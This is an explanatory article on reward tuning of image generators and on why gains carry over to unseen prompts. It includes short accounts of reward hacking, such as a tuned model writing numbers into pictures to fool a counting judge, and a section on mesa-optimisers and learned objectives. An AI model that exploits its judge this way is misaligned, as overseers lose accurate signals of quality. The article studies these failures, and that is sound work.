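# What image generators learn when reward tuning carries over to unseen prompts

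## How image generators are tuned on a reward

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which produces the base model. Many then use reward tuning, which trains the base model further so that its pictures score higher with a chosen scoring program, called the judge. Developers can tune on only a small share of the prompts that people will later type, so the tuned generator's performance on the others, called held-out prompts, matters a great deal.

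In an early experiment, described in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tuned a public image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, on prompts that named 45 common animals. The reward was the score from an aesthetic predictor, a program that estimates how highly people would rate the look of a picture. They then tested the tuned model on 38 other animals and on 50 ordinary objects, such as a toaster, none of which had appeared in the tuning prompts. The average score rose on both lists, though less on the objects. Black and colleagues remarked that one would more readily expect tuning to affect only the training prompts.

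If an image generator tuned on prompts about animals also starts to draw higher-scoring toasters, it is hard to say what it learned from those prompts without knowing what reward tuning does to the model.

### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. In pretraining, the developers mix real images with random noise and train the network to undo the mixing. In a flow model the mixture lies on a straight line between the two:

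$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1 .$$

Here $x_0$ is a real image, $x_1$ is pure noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network, with weights $\theta$, takes the mixture $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$, and returns a velocity $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, the direction in which the mixture should move. Pretraining fits this velocity to the difference $x_1-x_0$.

To draw a picture, the program starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the velocity back to $t=0$ in a few dozen small steps, each of which leaves the picture a little cleaner. The usual method adds no randomness after the start, so the opening noise, or seed, and the prompt determine the whole picture. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, write the finished image as a function of the two, $x_0=F_\theta(x_1,c)$. Reward tuning changes this function by changing $\theta$, so the same seed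 and prompt may produce a different picture afterward.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Pretraining rewards resemblance to the training images, which may have little to do with what a user or developer wants. Captions rarely mention file size, for instance, so no prompt can reliably ask for a picture that compresses well. Reward tuning goes after the score directly. It tries to raise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\,c,\;x_0\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\big],$$

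the average score $r$ over the training prompts and over the pictures that the model draws for them.

It is hard to work out which change in the weights would make a well-scored picture more likely, because nobody can readily compute the probability that a diffusion model will produce a given finished image. The same image could result from countless denoising paths. Black and colleagues avoided this problem by treating denoising as a decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The state at each step consists of the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next, less noisy image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is the judge's score for the finished picture.

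A single step, unlike the whole path, has a simple probability. The sampler draws the next image from a bell curve (a Gaussian) whose centre comes from the network, and the likelihood of any particular draw follows from a short formula. With it Black and colleagues could estimate how $J$ responds to the weights. They called the method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;\,r(x_0,c)\right].$$

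The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in which to change the weights to make a denoising step more likely. The formula multiplies this gradient by the score of the finished picture, sums over all the steps, and averages over many pictures. Steps that led to high scores therefore affect the weights most. The training program generates 256 pictures, sends them to the judge for scoring, adjusts the weights, and repeats the process with new pictures from the adjusted model. A variant uses each batch for several adjustments and limits how far the model can move on old data.

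This formula uses only the number the judge outputs, so the judge doesn't have to be differentiable or open to inspection. A routine that measures file size works as well as a neural network.

Raw scores make poor signals because some subjects score well however the model draws them. Black and colleagues therefore kept a running mean and spread of the scores for each prompt and used them to adjust each picture's score, so a picture of a wolf was compared only with other pictures of wolves.

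### Scores within a group

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought reinforcement learning of this kind to flow models and built the comparison into each update. They borrowed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the training of language models. For every prompt the model draws a group of $G$ pictures, 24 in their runs, and the $i$-th picture receives an advantage

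$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, the judge is an object detector, and the group has only four pictures. Liu and colleagues score each picture for a counting prompt by dividing the miscount by the number requested and subtracting the result from one. In this example, the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18.

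| Picture | Giraffes detected | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

The update makes the denoising steps behind picture A more likely and those behind D less likely. B and C have average rewards, so they don't affect the update. Every step of a picture is given the same advantage, from the early steps that fix the layout to the late ones that fill in detail. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, describes this equal credit as one of the method's main weaknesses. Much of the later work tries to identify which steps led to the reward.

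Dividing by the spread can make tiny score differences count as much as large ones. If the four scores were 0.80, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.78, the advantages would be exactly the same as before, even though the best and worst scores would differ by only 0.02. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. Judges that give a single overall grade often produce such close scores, and the update then responds as strongly to small quirks of the judge as to real differences in quality. In their runs with one such judge, UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark.

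If all four scores are equal, every numerator is zero and the group gives the model no direction. This is true whether the four pictures are all perfect or all failures with the same score. According to Zhang and Liu, the model can learn from a group only what differs among its samples.

### Where the differences come from

A group needs variety, and the flow model as described has no source of it beyond the seed. It also assigns no usable probability to a step, since each step has only one possible outcome. Liu and colleagues solved both problems by adding noise during training in such a way that, at every noise level, the overall distribution of images stays what it was. One training step reads

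$$x_{t+\Delta t}=\underbrace{x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t}_{\text{mean: depends on the network}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon}_{\text{noise: does not}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fresh random draw and $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$.

The network determines only the mean. The size of the noise depends on $t$ and on a constant $a$, which the experimenters choose by hand. Scores rose slowly at $a=0.1$ and faster at 0.7. Raising $a$ to 1.0 gave no further improvement, and larger values degraded the images until training failed. Liu and colleagues settled on 0.7. In DDPO, too, the network predicts the mean of each bell curve and the sampler sets its width.

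A language model computes its own uncertainty about the next word, and reinforcement learning can raise that uncertainty where exploration helps. A flow model has no such control. Zhang and Liu point out that it therefore cannot widen its search on a prompt where every sample fails. The network controls which image each seed produces, so tuning can still make the finished pictures less varied by leading many seeds to nearly the same image.

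The pictures generated during training are also rough. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps for training samples and 40 for the final images, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the scores it reached. Blurred detail and drifting colours did little harm because the update depends only on which pictures in a group are better than the others.

### What the judge measures

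Judges differ in what they measure, and above all in whether they take the prompt into account.

| Judge | How it arrives at a score | Takes account of the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Size of the picture after JPEG compression, with small or large files rewarded | No |
| Aesthetic predictor | Estimate of the rating people would give the picture, from 1 to 10 | No |
| Preference model | Estimate of how well people would like the picture as an answer to the prompt | Yes |
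| Object detector | Rules applied to the objects, counts, colours and positions it finds | Yes |
| Text reader | Share of the requested lettering that comes out right, by edit distance | Yes |
| Vision-language model | Similarity between its description of the picture and the prompt | Yes |

The aesthetic predictor in DDPO is a linear function of the features that CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, extracts from the picture. Its makers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings, and most of the images at the top of its scale are artworks. The detector rules come from GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects and their arrangement. Liu and colleagues used them as one of three judges, alongside a text reader and the preference model PickScore. For the vision-language judge, Black and colleagues had the model LLaVA describe each picture, then measured how much of the prompt's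 meaning the description contained.

If the judge never receives the prompt, making the same change to every picture may be enough to raise every score. That is less plausible when the judge is a detector that must find four giraffes for one prompt and a purple broccoli for the next. So when the judge scores only the picture, a rise in score on held-out prompts is weaker evidence that the generator has learned anything more elaborate.

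### The KL penalty

No judge measures exactly what its users care about. When Black and colleagues used their vision-language judge on prompts that asked for a given number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture. One image had the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Overoptimisation like this, where the score rises while what it was meant to measure gets worse, is the usual reason for adding a KL penalty.

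The penalty charges the tuned model for moving away from the base model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Since the tuned model and the base model use noise of the same size at each step, their bell curves differ only in their centres, and the divergence reduces to a multiple of a squared distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|m_\theta-m_{\text{base}}\|^2}{2s_t^2} .$$

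Here $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{base}}$ are the two centres, which depend on their models' velocities, and $s_t=\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}$ is the size of the noise in that step. Training subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward term, so moving the velocity away from the base model's improves the objective only if it raises the reward term by more than it raises this penalty.

Liu and colleagues trained the model with and without the penalty. When GenEval's detector supplied the reward, both versions reached 0.95 on the benchmark, up from 0.63 for the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. But on DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, the base model scored 4.07, the penalised model 4.01 and the unpenalised one only 2.77. When PickScore supplied the reward, image quality held up without the penalty, but the pictures converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly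 identical results.

Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. They picked by hand the last saved version of each model before its images began to deteriorate, citing earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty may add little beyond the effect of stopping training early. The runs of Liu and colleagues are evidence against this for flow models. Their penalised model reached the same benchmark score as the unpenalised one and kept its image quality, though it took longer to train.

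### After training, only the weights remain

The judge is no longer used once tuning ends. The tuned model generates images as the base model did, starting from a seed and a prompt and denoising repeatedly. Reward guidance, by contrast, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and uses the judge to steer each picture as it is generated. Black and colleagues compared the two methods on the prompt "wolf". Guidance took almost two minutes per picture and raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14. The tuned model took four seconds per picture and reached 6.63.

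So whatever raises the score of a toaster must lie in the changed weights. These changes are often kept in a separate part, such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The adapter leaves the base model's weight matrices as they are and adds to each of the chosen ones a correction built from two much thinner matrices, so that $W$ becomes $W+\lambda\,\Delta W$. Liu and colleagues trained adapters of rank 32. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the base model, setting it to one gives the tuned model, and values in between give partly tuned models without further training. Zhang and Liu vary $\lambda$ in their experiments. DDPO's main experiments used no such adapter and changed the denoising network's weights directly.

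### Reward-seeking without an assumed aim

One can call the tuned model reward-seeking in the purely descriptive sense that its pictures score higher than the base model's. Nothing so far supports the stronger reading that the model is trying to obtain something. The quantity $J$ belongs to the training program. The network takes in a prompt, a step number and a noisy image, and returns a velocity, so it neither receives nor outputs a score. It might still compute something like a score internally, but that would have to be tested by experiment. Even as a description of training, "maximise" can be too strong. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) uses "improve" instead, because the reward usually guides generation and is seldom the only thing wanted.

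Tuning on animal prompts can change a model's pictures of toasters because the same weights serve every prompt, so an update computed from some pictures usually affects others too. It is harder to explain why the change so often raises the score. There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true of the same model. The model may have acquired a learned objective, meaning an internal representation of what the judge rewards that the network uses to determine what it draws. Its default style may have shifted, so that every picture now has a look or layout that happens to score well, whatever the prompt. It may have concentrated on good images that the base model could already draw, producing on most seeds the kind of toaster that used to appear on a few. Or tuning may have improved a skill that many prompts share, such as placing one object to the left of another, so that practice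 on some prompts corrects the same fault on prompts the model never trained on.

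## What has been measured on unseen prompts

Black and colleagues tested two kinds of unseen prompt, those with new animals and those with objects such as toasters. Their 45 training animals ranged from ants and bees to whales and llamas, so most other animals resemble at least one of them, but a toaster does not. Later researchers have used "unseen" both for new combinations of familiar words and for elaborate prompts collected from users.

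Suppose developers tune a generator on prompts such as "a cat washing dishes" and "a duck playing chess". A tester could then change more or less of the prompt:

| What is new | Example of a test prompt | What it shares with the tuning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt string | a duck washing dishes | Animal, activity and sentence pattern |
| The subject | a capybara washing dishes | Activity and pattern, plus many similar animals |
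| The kind of subject | a toaster washing dishes | Activity and pattern |
| The activity | a duck taking an exam | Animal and pattern |
| The whole manner of the prompt | cinematic still of a stainless steel robot swimming in a pool | Very little |

These prompts are new only to reward tuning. The base model very likely met ducks, exams and stainless steel in pretraining.

### New strings made of familiar parts

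Some of the largest gains come from tests whose prompts differ from the training prompts in little but their wording. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator called FUDOKI, which represents a picture as 576 codes from a fixed vocabulary. At each denoising step, its network assigns probabilities to the codes, whereas an ordinary flow model returns a velocity. They tuned one copy with rewards from GenEval's detector and another with rewards from PickScore, then scored each on a separate set of test prompts.

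Reward tuning raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.93 on 2,212 GenEval test prompts and from 20.87 to 23.00 on 2,048 PickScore test prompts. Wan and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other random seeds, and the tuned models' averages changed by at most 0.004 on GenEval and about 0.02 on PickScore. They did not repeat the training because of its cost, so the variation between training runs is unknown. GenEval is also an easy test of whether the gains carry over, since its test prompts use the same object classes and the same six kinds of task as the training prompts.

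In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on new prompts that followed the same sentence patterns as the training prompts. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on three patterns: an animal with an activity, a coloured fruit or vegetable, and two objects in a spatial relation such as "under" or "on the left of". The last two patterns had only 40 training prompts each. Their preferred measure was CLIPScore, which uses the network CLIP to compute the similarity between a prompt and a picture. They then generated 1,600 images from the new prompts and compared the base model with DDPO and with their own method, B²-DiffuRL.

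| Pattern of the held-out prompts | Base model | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and activity | 0.3515 | 0.3698 | 0.3748 |
| Colour and fruit or vegetable | 0.3168 | 0.3175 | 0.3252 |
| Two objects and their relation | 0.2977 | 0.3134 | 0.3183 |

All the tuned models score higher than the base model, but DDPO's gain on coloured fruit is close to zero (0.0007). Transfer may have failed there, or the model may have learned little from the training prompts. Hu and colleagues plot the training scores only as curves, so it is hard to work out what share of each gain carried over.

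B²-DiffuRL tunes the last denoising steps first and gradually adds earlier ones. It takes one partly denoised image, finishes it several times with different noise, and learns from the best and worst results. Early in training, those two pictures share a layout and a general look, so style explains little of the difference in their scores. The method did slightly better than DDPO on all three patterns, though one would expect it to transfer less if only style transferred. This only suggests that more than style transfers, because by the end of training the method covers the whole denoising process and the pictures it compares share little more than their starting noise.

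### New animals and new object classes

DDPO's aesthetic experiment tested the tuned model on new subjects, and the effect was weaker on objects than on new animals. Black and colleagues published curves rather than a table, and the judge scored the images without the prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the effect extends to subjects outside the training list and is weaker for those less similar to the ones on it, but it doesn't show that the model got better at drawing what a new prompt describes.

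Wan and colleagues ran a stricter test with a judge that does check the prompt. They tuned FUDOKI for 3,000 steps with a small KL penalty, using prompts about 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes. They then scored it on prompts about the other 20, none of which had appeared in a training prompt. The last column of the table gives scores from FUDOKI's original publication, which used classifier-free guidance, a common sampling technique that exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt.

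| Skill | Base model, 20 unseen classes | Tuned model, 20 unseen classes | Base model with guidance, standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.738 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Two objects | 0.458 | 0.776 | 0.85 |
| Counting | 0.663 | 0.820 | 0.56 |
| Colours | 0.723 | 0.793 | 0.88 |
| Position | 0.325 | 0.715 | 0.68 |
| Attributes | 0.559 | 0.761 | 0.67 |
| Overall | 0.560 | 0.772 | 0.77 |

The position score more than doubled on objects that were not used in tuning, but the single-object score hardly changed. Both single-object scores are multiples of 1/80, so the difference between them may be only two or three images. The base model failed on more than a quarter of the single objects, so a ceiling effect can't explain the small change. The improvement that carried over was mostly in handling several objects at once, and much less in drawing any one of them.

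The overall gain of 0.21 is about two thirds of the 0.32 that Wan and colleagues obtained when training and testing used the same classes. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from separately trained models, and they give no score for the 60-class model on its own training classes.

Wan and colleagues tested both models without guidance, which the base model, FUDOKI, depends on heavily. On the standard benchmark, it scores 0.77 with guidance and 0.61 without. The tuned model's overall score on the unseen classes only matches the guided base model's score on the usual ones. The two sets of objects differ, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. Even so, part of the measured transfer may be that the tuned model follows prompts as closely without guidance as the base model does with it. Counting looks like an exception, because the guided base model scores only 0.56 on it. Scoring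 the guided base model on the same 20 classes would be a good control.

### New activities

The boldest claim in the DDPO experiments is that tuning carries over to new activities. Black and colleagues used the vision-language judge as the reward and tuned the model on the 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. They then generated images of "a capybara washing dishes", which has a new animal, and "a duck taking an exam", which has a training animal in a new activity. The pictures they show fit these prompts better than the base model's do. But they give no scores for the new activities, and we can't tell from a few printed samples how often the tuned model succeeds.

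They also argue that transfer took place among the training prompts themselves. The base model never succeeded on some of these, including "a dolphin riding a bike". They reason that the model would probably never have improved if it had been tuned on that prompt alone, because no picture would have earned a reward. So it must have learned from other prompts, perhaps ones with animals that the base model could already put on a bike.

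The argument is plausible but a little too strong. Black and colleagues' judge gives graded scores, so a dolphin beside a bike might score above a dolphin alone, and the model could get some training signal even when every picture fails. One could test the claim by tuning a second model on the dolphin prompt alone and comparing the two, but they did not do this.

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method at about the same time and, according to Black and colleagues, mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Their prompts included "a green colored rabbit" and "four wolves in the park". A model tuned this way has no other training prompts to learn from, so almost everything it does on unseen prompts comes from pretraining. Fan and colleagues worried that tuning might override the base model's skill, so they added a KL penalty to limit the damage.

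Black and colleagues later tuned one model on four of these prompts together, covering colour, number, composition and location. It scored higher than the published DPOK results on all four. However, the test used the training prompts, and the two methods differed in other ways, including the penalty. At most, the result suggests that one model can meet several demands at once without an obvious loss in performance.

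### Longer prompts from users

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, used test prompts that differed much more from the training prompts. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the same 45 animals and tested it on 500 complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of user prompts and preferences. These included prompts for a panda on a motorcycle and a cat riding a horse without a leg.

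They compared DDPO with several methods that learn from pairs of pictures by raising the probability of the better one and lowering that of the worse. Their own method, TailorPO, makes two versions of the next denoising step from the same noisy image and estimates which is more likely to lead to a high score. They tuned separate models for each of five rewards: JPEG file size, the aesthetic predictor, and the preference models ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. The gain on each set of prompts is the tuned model's score minus the base model's.

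| Judge | DDPO, animals | DDPO, complex prompts | TailorPO, animals | TailorPO, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size (smaller is better) | +68.1 | +49.0 | +98.8 | +91.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | +0.78 | +0.25 | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| ImageReward | +0.34 | +0.10 | +0.55 | +0.15 |
| HPSv2 | +0.49 | +0.45 | +0.86 | +0.85 |
| PickScore | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.11 |

How much of the gain carries over depends on the score used to measure it. With TailorPO, 93 percent of the gain in file size carries over to complex prompts, compared with 66 percent of the aesthetic gain and 27 percent of the ImageReward gain. This is roughly what one would expect if changes that suit every picture carry over easily, while a better match to the prompt has to be achieved separately for each prompt. HPSv2 is an exception, because it takes the prompt into account but nearly all of its gain carries over.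 It may give more weight to the general look of a picture than ImageReward does, but these scores aren't enough to tell.

Tuning can also lower scores on unseen prompts. SPO, a rival method, raised PickScore on the animal prompts from 20.20 to 20.38 but lowered it on the complex ones from 17.74 to 17.16. The complex prompts remained hard even for models whose scores rose. The base model averages 0.65 on ImageReward for the animal prompts and −0.04 for the complex ones, and the best tuned model raises the latter only to 0.25. Ren and colleagues asked ten people to compare pictures, but only for the animal prompts, so their evidence of transfer to complex prompts comes from automated scores and some sample images.

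Wan and colleagues found a clearer limit when they tested the FUDOKI model, tuned on GenEval prompts with a KL penalty, on two other benchmarks. On DPG-Bench, which has longer and more complex prompts, its overall score stayed flat, at 77.95 before tuning and 77.86 after. The model tuned on PickScore did slightly better, at 78.77. On T2I-CompBench++, which has prompts closer to GenEval's, the GenEval model improved on all seven measures. Its score rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for spatial relations and from 0.46 to 0.55 for colour, but barely changed for non-spatial relations, from 0.285 to 0.292.

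Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts, since several T2I-CompBench++ categories resemble the GenEval training set. They add that Flow-GRPO had shown similar gains on T2I-CompBench++. Neither benchmark uses the scoring program that supplied the reward, so the scoring method changed along with the prompts. But a change in scoring alone can't explain the flat result, because scores on T2I-CompBench++ rose despite such a change. More likely, training on short prompts about a few objects helps with similar short prompts and does little for a paragraph of description.

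### What training and test still share

Each of these tests keeps something from training. Hu and colleagues kept the sentence patterns. Wan and colleagues removed 20 object classes but kept GenEval's six tasks, so the test prompts still specify a number of objects or place one object beside another. Ren and colleagues changed the prompts almost entirely but kept the judge, and a model that has learned to exploit a weakness in a judge can do so on any prompt. For example, a model that learned to write the requested number into a picture instead of drawing that many animals might do the same with toasters.

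All of these models were pretrained, and the "unseen" classes on GenEval are everyday objects. The base FUDOKI model already drew 74 percent of them correctly when prompted for a single object. A held-out prompt therefore tests whether tuning changed how the model uses what it had already learned about, say, toasters, and not whether it can handle something it had never seen in any training.

The usual way of reporting transfer also hides a good deal. Nearly all the figures above are differences between two averages:

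$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\text{test}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid c)}\,r(x_0,c)-\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid c)}\,r(x_0,c)\Big].$$

The inner averages are over the pictures each model generates for a prompt $c$, and the outer average is over the test prompts. Very different changes in the pictures can give the same $\Delta$.

Suppose the base model draws ten toasters, of which two score 7 and eight score 5, for an average of 5.4. Tuning could raise the average to 6.6 by shifting the default style, giving every picture a glossier look worth 1.2 points. It could also raise the average to 6.6 without improving either kind of toaster, if the model learned to concentrate on good images it could already draw and produced the better kind on eight seeds out of ten.

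A repaired skill could produce the same figure. Perhaps the base model usually garbled the slots in the top of the toaster, and training on other objects with fine, regular detail fixed this on six more seeds. A learned objective could also produce it, in which case the individual pictures might follow any of the patterns just described.

We can't tell which of these possibilities is true from the training method either. Fan and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of the base model's own pictures only encourages the model to imitate the good examples in that set. Online reinforcement learning, which trains on new pictures from the model as it changes, may favour images well outside what the base model would produce. It may also just make the base model's better pictures more common, and both outcomes raise the average.

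Scores for separate skills help a little in choosing between explanations. Adding the same visual polish to every image would not place a bench on the correct side of a bear for each prompt, so it is a poor explanation of FUDOKI's gain in position. That gain could still come from a repaired skill, from more frequent use of layouts that the base model sometimes got right, or from a learned objective. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what each model draws for the same prompt and seed, and how often the base model already drew it correctly.

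## The view that the model has learned an objective

The most ambitious explanation of transfer is that the generator has learned an objective, meaning that reward tuning has built something like the judge into it. None of the papers on image generators described so far argues for this, so the case for it has to come from the wider literature on learned optimisation, which mostly concerns agents and language models.

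### Why an internal judge would explain a lot

A network that could estimate how the judge would score a picture of a toaster, and that drew accordingly, wouldn't need a separate habit for drawing toasters. If tuning had taught the generator only separate habits, such as how to light a wolf or frame a llama, it would have none to use for a toaster.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the general form of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They expect a model that computes its behaviour directly from an internal objective to keep pursuing that objective more reliably when circumstances change. They compare most organisms, such as plants, which carry out responses that evolution selected in advance, with humans, who pursue their own goals and can therefore do things new to evolution, such as building computers.

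Tuned models also raise their reward in ways that nobody specified. A file-size reward is a single number, so it doesn't indicate whether to empty the background, smooth the fur or mute the colours. Nobody told the counting model in the DDPO experiments to write the number into the picture, either. People often take this resourcefulness as a sign that a system has a goal.

Another argument is that a single objective is more economical to learn than many separate tricks. Black and colleagues tuned on as many as 398 prompts at once. A trick that helps only with wolves improves only when a wolf prompt comes up, whereas a shared estimate of the score could improve on every prompt. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related point about AI systems in general, calling reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires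 no unnecessary reasoning about means.

The estimate might be easier to learn than it seems. The aesthetic predictor is a weighted sum of CLIP's features, so if pretraining gave the generator similar features, tuning would only have to find roughly the right weights. Whether pretraining did so is an open question.

### Raising a reward, carrying information about it, and choosing by it

Saying that a tuned model "seeks reward" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

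| Claim | What has to be true | An everyday system of which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | One can describe the model as raising a reward | A bottle cap, which keeps the water in |
| Information | Something inside the model varies with the reward | A fuel gauge, which tracks the fuel but doesn't drive the car |
| Choice | The model evaluates possible outputs by that information and chooses accordingly | A chess program, which scores possible moves and plays the best |

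The measured gains on held-out prompts already establish the claim about behaviour, at least for some models and judges. A 2025 Redwood Research essay on the "behavioral selection model" uses "motivation" in this sense, to mean a summary of an AI system's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, without any claim about the mechanism inside. Such summaries are useful, but they can't explain transfer. Saying that the pictures of toasters improved because the model seeks reward, in this sense, only repeats that they improved.

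The view depends on the claim about choice, which Hubinger and colleagues make precise. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Their example is a bottle cap, which holds water very well, but only because its designer searched for a good design.

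In reward tuning, a training program adjusts the network's weights to raise $J$. Hubinger and colleagues call this program the base optimiser. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and the objective used in that search, which may differ from $J$, the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective, even if it is as trivial as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

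A generator can also carry information about reward without using it well. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, studied networks that build objects step by step and are meant to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. Their main test bed contained all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours, and one of the rewards depended on how many nodes had each colour. They trained some networks on graphs chosen by an outside rule and held back a tenth of the graphs for testing. On the harder rewards, these networks produced graphs with badly wrong frequencies, but reward estimates computed from their outputs were still reasonable, even for the held-back graphs.

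This is the closest parallel to an image generator with a general sense of what the judge scores highly. But these networks estimate the reward by design, because their training rule ties certain outputs to it, while an image generator's training doesn't require any estimate of the score.

### The reward implied by the probabilities

The mathematics of the KL penalty seems at first to offer a shortcut to a learned objective. Suppose training could choose any distribution of finished pictures $p(x_0\mid c)$ for a prompt $c$, and tried to make

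$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

as large as possible. One can find the best distribution without calculus. First define a candidate,

$$p^*(x_0\mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid c)\,e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)},$$

where $Z(c)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Then substitute it into the quantity above, which becomes

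$$\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. It is the base model's distribution with each picture's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the picture's score.

Suppose for some prompt the base model produces a drawing with probability 0.1 and a photograph with probability 0.9. The judge scores the drawing 6 and the photograph 5, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

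| | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimal probability | $\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{base}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.1 | 6 | 16,275 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Photograph | 0.9 | 5 | 19,824 | 0.55 | −0.25 |

The drawing's share rises from 0.1 to about 0.45. It would rise above 0.999 with a much weaker penalty ($\beta=0.1$), but only to 0.12 with a much stronger one ($\beta=5$).

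One can also run the calculation backward. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x_0,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

In the example, the values in the last column of the table differ by exactly 1 between the two pictures, as do their rewards. The term with $Z(c)$ adds 5.25 to both values, which gives the scores of 6 and 5. So anyone who knew how often the two models produce each picture could recover the judge's scores, up to a constant for each prompt. This does not by itself show that the reward is stored in the model, though it can seem to.

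But the same calculation works for any tuned model, whether it came from a good judge, a bad judge or a random disturbance of the weights. If the model has the distribution $q$, we can define a reward $r_q=\beta\log(q/p_{\text{base}})$, and putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives $q$ back. The model is therefore the exact optimum for some reward, as long as it draws nothing that the base model could never draw. If a random disturbance makes the pictures more orange, the implied reward favours orange pictures, though nobody chose that reward and the network needn't represent it. The implied reward is analogous to the bottle cap's objective, and it supports only the claim about behaviour.

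Comparing the implied reward with the judge's actual scores would tell us more. If the two agreed closely on held-out prompts, over many pairs of pictures, that would be a substantial finding about how the tuning generalises, though it would still be about how often the model draws particular pictures. The comparison would also be hard to make, because nobody can readily compute the probability of a finished picture.

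### A push toward pictures that will score well

A result from control theory comes closer to describing what happens inside the denoising process. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, begin with the value of a half-finished picture. In the notation used so far, it is

$$V_t(x_t,c)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta}\;\big|\;x_t\big].$$

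This is a kind of average, weighted toward high scores, over all the ways in which the base model might finish the noisy picture $x_t$. They prove that the ideal tuned model moves as the base model does at each step, plus an extra push

$$u^*(x_t,t,c)=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\beta}\,\nabla_{x_t}V_t(x_t,c),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise that the sampler adds. The gradient $\nabla V_t$ is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture raises its value fastest. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, build their tuning method on the same relation.

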